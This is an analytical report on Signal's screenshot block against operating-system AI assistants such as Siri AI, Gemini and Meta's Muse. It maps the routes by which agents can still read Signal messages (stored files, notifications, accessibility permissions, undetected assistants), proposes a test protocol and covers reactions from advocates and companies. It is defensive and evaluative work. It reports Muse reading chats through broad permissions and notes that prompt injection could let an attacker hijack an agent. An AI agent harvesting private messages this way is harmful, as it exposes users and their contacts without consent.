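The Mac developer Manton Reece tested part of Meta's defence. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes how he added code to his own app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's sandbox, and tried to open the Messages database. macOS refused because the app lacked Full Disk Access. He then tried going through another program that might have that access, and macOS displayed a permission request that Aten would surely have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably doesn't read the database without permission.

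That result covers only the stored database. Reuters later found that Muse could get Signal text on a Mac with the accessibility and screenshot tools, which do not require the database. Muse could probably have read an open Messages window the same way. If Aten had granted accessibility and screenshot permissions during setup, Muse could have read the chat from the screen, and Aten and Meta could both have been right about Full Disk Access. Nobody has published a record of the settings on Aten's Mac at the time, so this is unconfirmed. But the possibility makes Meta's assurance that Muse needed Full Disk Access to read Messages look too broad.

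Aten's claim is better treated as a credible complaint, though TechRadar's headline presents it as established. Aten may have forgotten a permission, and as Reece points out, it is very hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. A tester can avoid this problem by writing down the settings beforehand, sending a known message, repeating the request and changing one permission at a time. Accounts like Aten's are still a good source of things to test. In this case, Muse volunteered the suggestion, which the Reuters test did not reproduce.

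Aten's complaint also led to changes at Apple, which said in early October that it would flag AI requests for data on Macs. In the week of Paul's article, Apple changed the operating system to give people more control. According to Bot Mutiny, the update restricted the accessibility route and introduced permissions meant for agents. The Mac result in the Reuters test therefore applies to Macs before the update.

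People who installed Muse earlier may still need to check their settings. Bot Mutiny reported that when Apple tested more specific Mac permissions, it did not revoke access that users had already approved. If the finished update works the same way, Muse would keep any broad access a user gave it in September until the user withdrew it. Apple's update does not change Android, where Muse used notifications.

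### The missing test of Siri AI and Gemini

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Siri AI or Gemini on Signal, before or after the block. Pogorelec's iPhone screenshot comes closest, but it did not involve Siri. Signal's unpublished forensic work may show what such a test would find.

An independent group could settle most of the matter in a few weeks. It would need an iPhone that supports Siri AI and at least two Android phones with Gemini, one from Google and one from another manufacturer, because Signal's detection may not work equally well on both. A separate phone would send the messages. The test would go roughly like this:

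1. Record the versions of the operating system, Signal and the assistant, along with every relevant setting.
2. Set Signal's notifications to hide names and content, so that the assistant can't get the message from them.
3. Send a message containing four words drawn at random from a list of 7,776. An assistant would have about one chance in 3.7 quadrillion of guessing them in order.
4. Open the chat and put the phone through one of the situations in the table below.
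5. Look for the words in the assistant's answer, in its history, in files outside Signal's own storage and in whatever data leaves the phone.
6. Restore the phone to its starting state and repeat with new words.

| Situation | What it would mean if the words turned up |
|---|---|
| Chat open, assistant never called | The assistant captures the screen unprompted |
| Assistant opened to ask about tomorrow's weather | Opening the assistant is enough to capture the chat |
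| Assistant asked about the chat, block off | The assistant can read Signal when the user asks |
| Assistant asked about the chat, block on | The block fails |
| First request on Android with Signal's default settings | Signal reacts too late |

The run with the block off is a control. If the testers can't find the words in that run, failing to find them with the block on doesn't show that the block works. They should also send some of the words inside a photograph. An assistant that reports the typed words but not those in the photograph is probably reading the structured description of the screen rather than an image of it, so the testers would learn which kind of capture the block has to stop.

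Restoring the phone is especially important on Android, where Signal waits 90 days before repeating its prompt. Without a restore, later runs would differ from a new user's experience. Reinstalling Signal between runs should avoid this.

Tests also need enough runs. If Signal blocked 20 requests out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 successes out of 300, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Testers could automate most of this work on Android, where a race condition between Signal and the screenshot might cause only occasional failures.

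An assistant might read a chat and decline to repeat it, so testers have to examine storage and network traffic as well as its answers. On Android, they could search other apps' files using a phone with its usual restrictions removed. Apple lends some security researchers special iPhones for similar work. A text search could miss a saved screenshot, so testers should also look for new image files and run text recognition on them.

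Encrypted traffic is harder to read, but the testers can still measure its size. They could ask the agent the same question with a chat full of text on screen and then with an empty one, and compare how much data the phone sends. A consistent difference of several hundred kilobytes would suggest that the phone had sent an image. A small difference would be ambiguous, because the text of a whole screen is only a few kilobytes.

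## Routes by which an agent could still reach Signal messages

Even if the block stopped every screenshot, agents would have other ways to reach Signal messages. In the November post, Whittaker calls the remedy "incomplete" because it leaves "other more sneaky ways" for agents to get an app's data. She gives one example, reading files already on the device.

An agent could also read messages through notifications or accessibility permissions. Signal may fail to detect an assistant on Android, it has no block on Macs, and users can turn the block off. A message can also leak from a contact's device, whatever the sender does.

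The Reuters test of Muse demonstrated some of these routes, but nobody appears to have published a case of an agent reading Signal's stored messages.

### Stored files

On phones, ordinary apps can't reach Signal's encrypted database. Apple or Google could give its own assistant access, but there is no evidence that either has.

Computers are more open than phones because a program on a Mac or Windows PC usually runs with the rights of the person who started it and can open many of that person's files. Agents that do this are already popular. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's computer. Bergmann (2026) writes in *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* that Muse and similar agents search documents, emails, messages and photos on Macs.

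Neither report shows an agent opening Signal's database. The database's encryption is still an obstacle, though how much of one depends on how well the computer protects the key. Photos and documents that someone has saved from Signal to an ordinary folder are easier for an agent to reach.

The screenshot block has no effect on any of this, but users can limit what an agent would find. If they set disappearing messages to one week, the database holds roughly a week of conversation instead of years. Users can also refuse to give an agent access to the whole disk.

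Apple is making that access harder to grant. On 2 October it warned that as AI agents become more capable, "the risks associated with this level of access will grow substantially", according to KBY Technologies' *Signal Blocks OS AI Agents; macOS 27.3 Full Disk Access Changes*. The second test version of macOS 27.3 followed on 16 November. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what happens there when a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list:

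1. The default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders the user picks.
2. To give the app everything, the user must click "Bypass System Protections" instead.
3. The user then clicks a red "OK" button for each type of data that the app could reach.
4. Only then can the user turn on Full Disk Access and confirm with a password.

Tsai complained that apps could not specify which folders they needed, so they had to send users into the macOS settings with instructions. A later test version of macOS fixed at least part of this. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reported on 4 December that a feature called Private Folders lets an app request particular sensitive folders. Apple was still testing the update then, so most Macs did not have it.

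### Notifications

The block covers Signal's windows but not its notifications, so a screenshot of the home screen can still include a banner with a friend's message. Software with access to notifications can read the message without a screenshot.

Muse used such access on Android, and Gemini can get it too. The anoni.net community's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) summarises EFF's October review of Google's controls. Gemini can read notifications once a user turns on Device Assistance in its list of connected apps. Gemini also needs Device Assistance to set a timer, so EFF thinks most people already have it on. Users who turned it on for timers may also have let Gemini read their Signal notifications.

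Google offers no way to exclude Signal from this, and a user who turns Device Assistance off also loses the timer. No one has published a test of Gemini reading a Signal notification, but Google built it to read notifications, so it very likely can.

On an iPhone, Siri Suggestions may use notifications, but ordinary apps can't read them.

Signal users can close this route themselves by selecting "No Name or Content", which Activist Checklist, a set of security guides, lists under Settings > Notifications > Notification Content. The notification then shows only that a message has arrived. This is the most dependable of the settings because Signal never passes the text to the operating system, so the user doesn't have to trust Apple's or Google's promises about notifications.

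The setting applies to one device. People who also use Signal on a computer need to change it there.

### Accessibility permissions

The block doesn't stop software with the accessibility permission from reading the text in Signal's window.

Muse's success shows that the route works on the Mac, at least in combination with screenshots. For Android, the only evidence is Whittaker's statement that third-party agents use accessibility settings "in many cases". She doesn't name the cases or describe a test on Signal. iPhones don't give ordinary apps such a permission. On Windows, a program can often read the text in another program's window without special permission, and Signal's Screen security doesn't prevent this.

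Android and Mac users can check which apps have the permission and remove any agent from the list. The agent will then be less useful, since many of its tasks involve operating other apps.

Apple's planned Mac update partly addresses Whittaker's complaint about agents that use accessibility settings. According to KBY Technologies, Apple is splitting the current setting into Accessibility, for assistive tools, and System & App Protection Override, which other software that controls apps must use. Users can make an app ask every time, and an indicator appears while it is controlling another app. This makes it harder for an agent to read a chat without the user noticing, but an agent with permission can still read it.

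### Assistants that Signal misses on Android

An assistant that Signal doesn't detect can still read the chat. Nobody outside Signal can say how large this gap is, but users can close it by turning on Screen security manually, which is little inconvenience for those who rarely take screenshots.

### Why Macs have no block

Signal has no reliable way to block screenshots on a Mac because macOS protects apps only against continuous recording, as *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* explains. An agent typically takes separate screenshots between actions instead of recording continuously, so this protection doesn't affect it. Windows has a flag that covers both kinds of capture, which lets Signal protect messages there.

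Signal could still have used the recording protection on Macs, which would have kept chats out of some recordings. But a switch labelled "Screen security" would have given Mac users false confidence that agents were blocked, so Signal was probably right to tell them that they have no block.

Its advice is to add Signal to Excluded Apps under System Settings > Siri. Pogorelec says this protects against "proactive access" by Siri AI, which suggests Siri might still read a chat when the user asks. EFF found that on iPhones the setting also stops Siri from reading chats on request. If the Mac setting works the same way, it should block both kinds of access.

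It does nothing about Muse or any other agent that the user installs. Mac users have to control those agents through macOS permissions, and the coming update won't revoke permissions they have already granted.

A Mac linked to a user's Signal account can also expose messages that Block Siri AI protects on their iPhone, because it receives the same new messages. People who no longer use Signal on an old Mac can remove that Mac from their linked devices.

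### When a user turns the block off

Whittaker warns that turning off the block will "break our privacy guarantees" and may also expose contacts' messages. The contacts have no say, and nothing in Signal's announcement suggests they would find out.

iPhone and Windows users can reduce the risk by first excluding Signal from Siri or Recall. Android users have no equivalent setting for Gemini's screen context.

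The table gives the status of each route. "Shown" means that testers obtained Signal text this way, and "possible" means that the system appears to allow it but no one has published a test on Signal.

| Route | Android | iPhone | Mac | Windows 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's stored database | Closed to ordinary apps | Closed to ordinary apps | Possible | Possible |
| Notifications | Shown with Muse | Possible for Siri only | Possible, from banners on the screen | Possible |
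| Accessibility tools | Possible | Closed to ordinary apps | Shown with Muse, alongside screenshots | Possible |
| Screenshots with Signal's default settings | Possible if Signal misses the assistant | Blocked, but untested with Siri | Shown with Muse, alongside accessibility tools | Blocked, according to Microsoft |
| Screenshots with the block off | Possible | Possible for Siri, unless the user excludes Signal | No block to turn off | Possible |

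The iPhone protects Signal messages from agents best, mainly because iOS gives ordinary apps little access to each other. Most of the remaining risk comes from Siri AI.

### Other people's devices

A contact's phone or computer has the same weaknesses, but the sender can't change its settings. Signal explains on its help page that Screen security prevents screenshots only on the user's own device. Disappearing messages help a little, because the timer also removes the message from the contact's database, though not from an assistant's history.

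This risk grows quickly with the size of a group. If each of n members independently has a chance p of having at least one exposed device, the chance that all of them are safe is (1 - p)^n, so the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 - (1 - p)^n.

Nobody knows the real value of p. With an invented value of 10% and a group of ten, the chance that everyone is safe is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one member is exposed is about 65%. The table also gives the result for a second invented value, 2%.

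| Members | At least one exposed if p = 2% | At least one exposed if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | Over 99% |

If one member of the group of ten secures all their own devices, the group's risk at p = 10% falls only from 65% to 61%. A default that cuts each member's risk from 10% to 2% lowers the group's risk to 18%. This is a strong argument for Signal's decision to turn the block on by default for iPhone users, and for Whittaker's demand that developers be able to opt out on behalf of all their users.

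Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but people in a group tend to resemble each other. Colleagues may all have Macs from the same employer, and a group of friends in France may all have iPhones on which Apple doesn't yet offer Siri AI. This clustering usually lowers the chance that a group has an exposed member, because it concentrates exposed people in fewer groups. For example, if half of all groups had p = 0 and the other half had p = 20%, the average would still be 10%, but only about 45% of ten-person groups would have an exposed member.

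Even on an exposed device, an agent may not read any messages. The owner may never use the assistant, or may use it only when Signal is closed. Suppose, again with an invented number, that an agent on an exposed device has a 5% chance of reading any given message. The chance that any agent in the group of ten reads a particular message is then only about 5%, because 1 - (1 - 0.1 × 0.05)^10 is 0.049.

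The risk grows over a long conversation. If the 5% chance applied separately to each of 100 messages, an agent on an exposed device would almost certainly read at least one, and the group's risk would return to about 65%. In practice an agent reads a whole screen at a time, so the messages it reads would come in clusters. Still, a person who sends one sensitive message to a group faces much less risk than a group that discusses sensitive matters every day.

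### What developers can do without Apple, Google or Microsoft

Whittaker writes that developers "lack robust tools" to keep agents out, and she calls on the makers of operating systems to supply them. If this means that only those companies can close the remaining routes, it is too strong. Signal could close or narrow several of them itself:

- **Notifications:** Signal could hide message text by default. This would stop every agent that reads notifications.
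- **Missed assistants on Android:** It could turn on Screen security for everyone, as it did on Windows 11.
- **Accessibility on Android:** Android 16 lets an app mark sensitive content so that only software declared as an accessibility tool can read it. Whittaker doesn't mention whether Signal uses this.
- **Stored messages:** Signal could derive the database key from a passphrase that the user types each time the app starts. An agent that copied the files would then find no key with them.
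- **Contacts' devices:** A disappearing-message timer already applies to everyone in a chat. Signal could let a group require the screenshot block in the same way, at least on systems that support it.

Most of these would annoy people. Many users want to see who has written and what about, and a messenger that required a passphrase before showing new messages would be unpopular. Whittaker makes the more careful claim that developers can't easily restrict AI access without "drastic compromises" to the app. That claim is largely correct, although the Android 16 protection may be an exception because it is designed to leave screen readers working.

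It is unclear whether an agent could still read Signal messages through screenshots on an iPhone. In *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, a question on Apple's developer site, a developer notes that Apple's `.privacySensitive()` marker hides content in lock-screen widgets but doesn't appear to stop screenshots of an open app. The developer adds that some banking, authenticator and secure messaging apps protect their screens anyway, without an official tool for doing so.

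Signal depends on operating system makers to close two of the routes. It can't block screenshots on a Mac until Apple provides a reliable way to do it, and it can't stop an operating system maker from giving its own assistant special access to the screen or files.

Excluded Apps showed how quickly a maker can act, but Apple has been more willing to restrict other companies' agents than to give developers control over its own assistant. KBY Technologies cites The Register as observing that the new Mac permissions protect users from outside agents, while Siri remains a separate feature with its own switch.

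## How advocates, companies, the press and users responded

Digital-rights groups welcomed Signal's block or shared the worry behind it. Apple, Google and Microsoft have said almost nothing about it in public.

### EFF's verdict and its own campaign

Four days after the announcement, EFF's Klosowski called the block "a useful new barrier" and told readers that it was on by default, so they only had to update the app. That is right for iPhones but too reassuring for Android, where the protection starts only once Signal detects an assistant and one tap on the prompt can turn it off.

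"Useful new barrier" is a modest and fair description. A barrier can be worth having even if there are ways around it, and Klosowski says screen analysis is only one way Apple's and Google's features read apps. EFF is judging the design, though, because nobody has yet published a test of Siri or Gemini against the block.

Earlier in 2026, EFF had started a campaign called Encrypt It Already. One of its requests was that people be able to tell the operating system's AI not to access an app, even if they lost some features as a result. EFF also wanted the setting to be "straightforward and easy to understand". Klosowski recalled in October that EFF had thought neither Google's controls for Gemini nor Apple's for its AI features met that standard at the time.

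Apple granted the request in iOS 27.2 with Excluded Apps, which bars Siri from the apps a user picks. Google has not, and its help page for Gemini's screen context listed no such option as of 29 November, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*. Someone who wants Gemini to read recipes on the screen but not Signal chats therefore has to rely on Signal's screenshot block.

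EFF asked for the phone's owner to have the choice, while Signal wants developers to have one too. That is why EFF could declare a victory in October while Signal still saw a need for its block in November. EFF went a little beyond its own request by praising a developer's default, but the two positions are reasonably compatible because the user can still change the setting.

EFF is not neutral, since Whittaker's November post thanks her "allies" and links to EFF's October article. But EFF had studied Apple's and Google's controls independently and gave Apple credit for improving its own. Its opinion is good evidence of what those controls offer, but weaker evidence of whether Signal's technical method works.

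### Stronger claims from other advocates

Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's head of strategy and global affairs, went much further than EFF. He told Politico that the ability of billions of devices to spy permanently on their users "makes the Edward Snowden revelations look like a joke", according to TechSpot's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default* (2026). Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting communications on a huge scale.

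The comparison to Snowden's disclosures is exaggerated, because his documents described surveillance already under way, while Tiwari describes something devices could do. Siri AI runs only on newer iPhones whose owners opt in, and Apple and Google both describe screen reading mainly as a response to a user's request.

Tiwari's legal argument was more persuasive. Although Signal itself has almost no data to hand over, a government that wants someone's private messages could ask a technology company for the data its agent has collected, without breaking any encryption or planting malware on the person's phone.

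The maker of an assistant can hand over only the data it keeps. If Apple's privacy terms are accurate, a court might get very little from Apple. Google saves Gemini conversations by default and could presumably produce them, so Tiwari's argument is much stronger against Google than against Apple. There appears to be no public case of a government getting Signal messages this way.

Gus Hosein, who runs the campaign group Privacy International, said that a thief who steals a phone today does not get access to the owner's whole life, but "we're undoing all those safeguards by inviting AI agents onto these devices". An agent doesn't unlock the phone for a thief, so his point applies better to an attacker who takes control of the agent through prompt injection. That attacker could get messages, emails and payment details together instead of having to break into each app.

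Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser to the European digital-rights network EDRi, wants "serious limits" on agents' access to data, according to TechSpot. She warned that operating-system makers could "effectively decide how much privacy we are allowed to have", even for people who have deliberately chosen a private service. Whittaker makes much the same complaint about confidential computing.

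Hosein and Domínguez de Olazábal were talking about agents in general, so their remarks are not evidence that Signal chose the right defence. Most doubts about the defence come from people who sympathise with it, including Whittaker, who calls it incomplete. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* asks whether users can protect their conversations at all once their contacts turn on an AI assistant.

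### What the companies said and did

Apple, Google and Microsoft did not immediately respond to requests for comment from the security news site CyberScoop on the day of the announcement (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*). Three days later, Google and Microsoft declined to comment to The Record, and Apple did not immediately reply, according to Smalley. TechSpot reported that by 25 November all three had declined to comment on Signal's claims.

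None of these companies has publicly confirmed or denied Whittaker's most serious claim, that agents are capturing and storing Signal data. Apple's silence is weak evidence of anything, even though it could easily have pointed to its privacy terms. Large companies often refuse to discuss complaints from app makers, and both Apple and Google were in talks with Signal at the time.

Whittaker was less restrained on social media, where she wrote that operating system makers were "integrating agents recklessly", Starks reported. In the post, she called herself cautiously optimistic about those talks. She may well believe both, but the public criticism also puts pressure on the companies to offer something.

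As of early December, none of the three appears to have changed a product in response to the block. Apple had released Excluded Apps almost four weeks before the announcement. In early October, it had also announced its stricter Mac permissions, which restrict other companies' agents.

Meta faced more direct pressure over Muse from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom. In October, the office warned that AI agent products "may amplify and accelerate risks" to consumers. In the week after Signal's announcement, it said Meta had committed to a "voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme" for Muse, which by then was available in the UK. Meta, which had earlier replied that Muse uses only the permissions people grant, said it had "engaged constructively" with regulators.

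The scheme is voluntary, and it is unclear what Meta must report, so it may have little effect. The office's planned guidance on how privacy law applies to AI agents could matter more to Signal, which can't pressure Apple and Google by threatening to leave Android and iOS. Both companies have to follow data protection law, so if the guidance covers agents built into operating systems, Signal may get some of what it has been asking them for.

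### How accurate the news reports were

Deccan Chronicle's *Signal Restricts Screenshots To Block Gemini, Siri AI From Reading Messages* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report, appeared about seven hours before the CyberScoop and Engadget articles. It quoted Signal's word "incomplete" directly below the headline. But according to the photo caption, Signal was turning on the restrictions by default on "people's phones", which is true only of iPhones.

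Several other outlets made the same mistake. One was the trade publication SC Media, whose brief *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) summarised a report by The Register. This is how six reports compare:

| Report | Description of Android | Signal's caveats | Test of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deccan Chronicle, reprinting Reuters | On by default, in the caption | Calls the block incomplete | None known |
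| Smalley, The Record | Wrong in the opening, right further down | Stored files, no block on Macs | None |
| Shanklin, Engadget | On by default, in the headline | Calls the block incomplete | None known |
| Starks, CyberScoop | On by default, except in a quotation from Whittaker | None | None |
| SC Media | Same as the iPhone | Weaker protection on Macs, risk if users turn it off | None |
| Pogorelec, Help Net Security | Correct | Stored files, no block on Macs, risk if users turn it off | One ordinary screenshot |

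TechCrunch followed on 21 November with a headline about Signal restricting mobile screenshots, according to Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026). "Restricts" describes the change on Android and iOS more accurately than "blocks by default".

Signal is partly to blame for the confusion. Whittaker's post explains the Android measure mainly in a footnote, and Signal's German press release seems to have blurred the difference between the two platforms in the other direction. *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026), an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, cites the release as saying that Signal restricts screenshots on both iOS 27 and Android whenever it detects an assistant, but on iPhones Signal restricts them whether or not it detects one.

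The mistake can affect what people do. Android users who read that Signal blocks screenshots by default have no reason to turn on Screen security themselves, even though Signal can't detect the assistant on some of their phones. German iPhone users may wonder why their screenshots show a logo when they have never opened Siri.

Smalley also wrote that Muse "broke into" Signal conversations. In the tests that Reuters published on 18 November, Muse used permissions it received during setup and did not break through any protection. Readers who take "broke into" to mean that Muse exploited a flaw may wait for Signal to fix it, when the remedy is to withdraw a permission.

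Of these reporters, only Pogorelec appears to have tried the block, and that test did not involve an assistant. A reporter with a recent iPhone could have asked Siri to summarise an open chat with the block on and then off. This would have taken about five minutes and provided the first public evidence of whether the block stops Siri from answering.

### People who need screenshots

As of early December, nobody appears to have published a survey of what Signal's users think of the block. Comments on Hacker News or Signal's community forum can't replace one, because people who have just failed to take a screenshot are more likely to post than people who never noticed the change.

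People sometimes badly need screenshots. If a woman receives threats on Signal from a former partner, for example, a screenshot is the quickest way to save them, with the sender's name and the time, for the police or a lawyer.

Signal responds that people can turn the block off. The setting is on the recipient's own phone, so someone who sends threats can't stop the recipient from saving them. The recipient can pause the block for 10 minutes on an iPhone, and on Android can take screenshots as usual until Signal detects an AI assistant. This is a good answer for messages that stay in the chat.

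The setting is less helpful for disappearing messages. If the man sets his messages to vanish after 30 seconds, she may not find the setting in time. She could photograph the screen if she has another phone or a camera within reach. Signal could help by offering the 10-minute pause right after a failed screenshot. This should be possible on an iPhone because iOS notifies an app when the user takes a screenshot.

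Other people lose the ability to take screenshots but gain nothing, such as those who use their iPhone in Chinese, which Siri AI did not support as of 29 November. The block may be worse for people whose reading aids capture the screen, a concern that heise online's *Messenger Signal criticizes Microsoft's recall* raised about the Windows block.

### Whether the block limits people more than agents

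The block certainly takes something away from iPhone owners, and it benefits them only if Siri has no other way to read the screen. On Android, it wouldn't have stopped Muse from reading Signal messages in the Reuters test, because Muse got them from notifications. A sceptic could fairly conclude that Signal has inconvenienced millions of people and left agents with plenty of other ways to read their messages.

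Part of the reply is that a person can turn the block off and Siri presumably can't. An agent with the accessibility permission might be able to turn it off too, but it would have little reason to, because it could already read the text in the window.

Signal also had no narrower tool that it could apply for everyone. Apple's Excluded Apps list is better than Signal's block for iPhone owners who take screenshots, because it still lets them do so. But Signal can't add itself to that list on anyone's phone, and most people never look through their privacy settings. Signal's default block mainly helps those people and the people they write to.

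Another objection is that anyone can photograph a screen with a second phone. But the block is aimed at software that copies messages without anyone deciding to share them, and such software can't take that photograph. Signal isn't trying to stop disloyal friends.

This objection has some basis, because users who can't take screenshots on their own phone may wrongly assume that nobody else can copy the chat either, and write more freely than they should.

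### Who decides for a group chat

Some people want an assistant to read their chats. Cluley acknowledges that they may find it very convenient for an assistant to look at the screen and add an event to the calendar. They own the phone and the messages were sent to them, so they might reasonably ask why Signal should interfere.

Reuter answers with the example of "Onkel Dieter", who has his AI assistant summarise the encrypted family group chat. From then on, the chat is no longer private for anyone in it. Reuter adds that the same is true of chats in political groups, companies and public authorities.

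Dieter could reply that people have always been free to share the messages they receive. He could show his niece's message to his wife or ask a neighbour to explain a word, and few people would say his niece had a right to stop him. If he has poor eyesight or reads German slowly, he may not be able to take part in the group without the summary.

However, a neighbour sees one message and may forget it by the next day, while an assistant reads everything on the screen and may send it to a company's server, and the rest of the family has no way to find out. TechSpot reports that regulators are paying particular attention to people like the niece, who have never used the agent but whose messages and holiday pictures it can read on a friend's phone.

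Critics also worry that companies will use such data to train AI or target advertising. The training concern applies more to Gemini than to Siri, because Google trains on conversations by default, while Apple asks users first.

The encryption still protects the messages on their way to the phones, so Reuter goes too far in suggesting that Dieter's summary defeats its whole purpose. But in the conflict between Dieter and his family, Signal seems right to block the assistant by default, because Dieter can change the setting in a few seconds. If Signal allowed the assistant by default, his niece could only keep her messages from it by no longer writing to the group.

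The setting could be better designed for both Dieter and his niece. Dieter now has to unblock all of Signal to get a summary of one group, which also exposes any chat he has with his doctor. Signal could let him turn off the block for a single chat and post a notice there when he does, as it already does when someone changes the timer for disappearing messages. The notice would reveal something about how Dieter uses his phone, which he might resent, but his niece would know the block was off before she wrote her next message.
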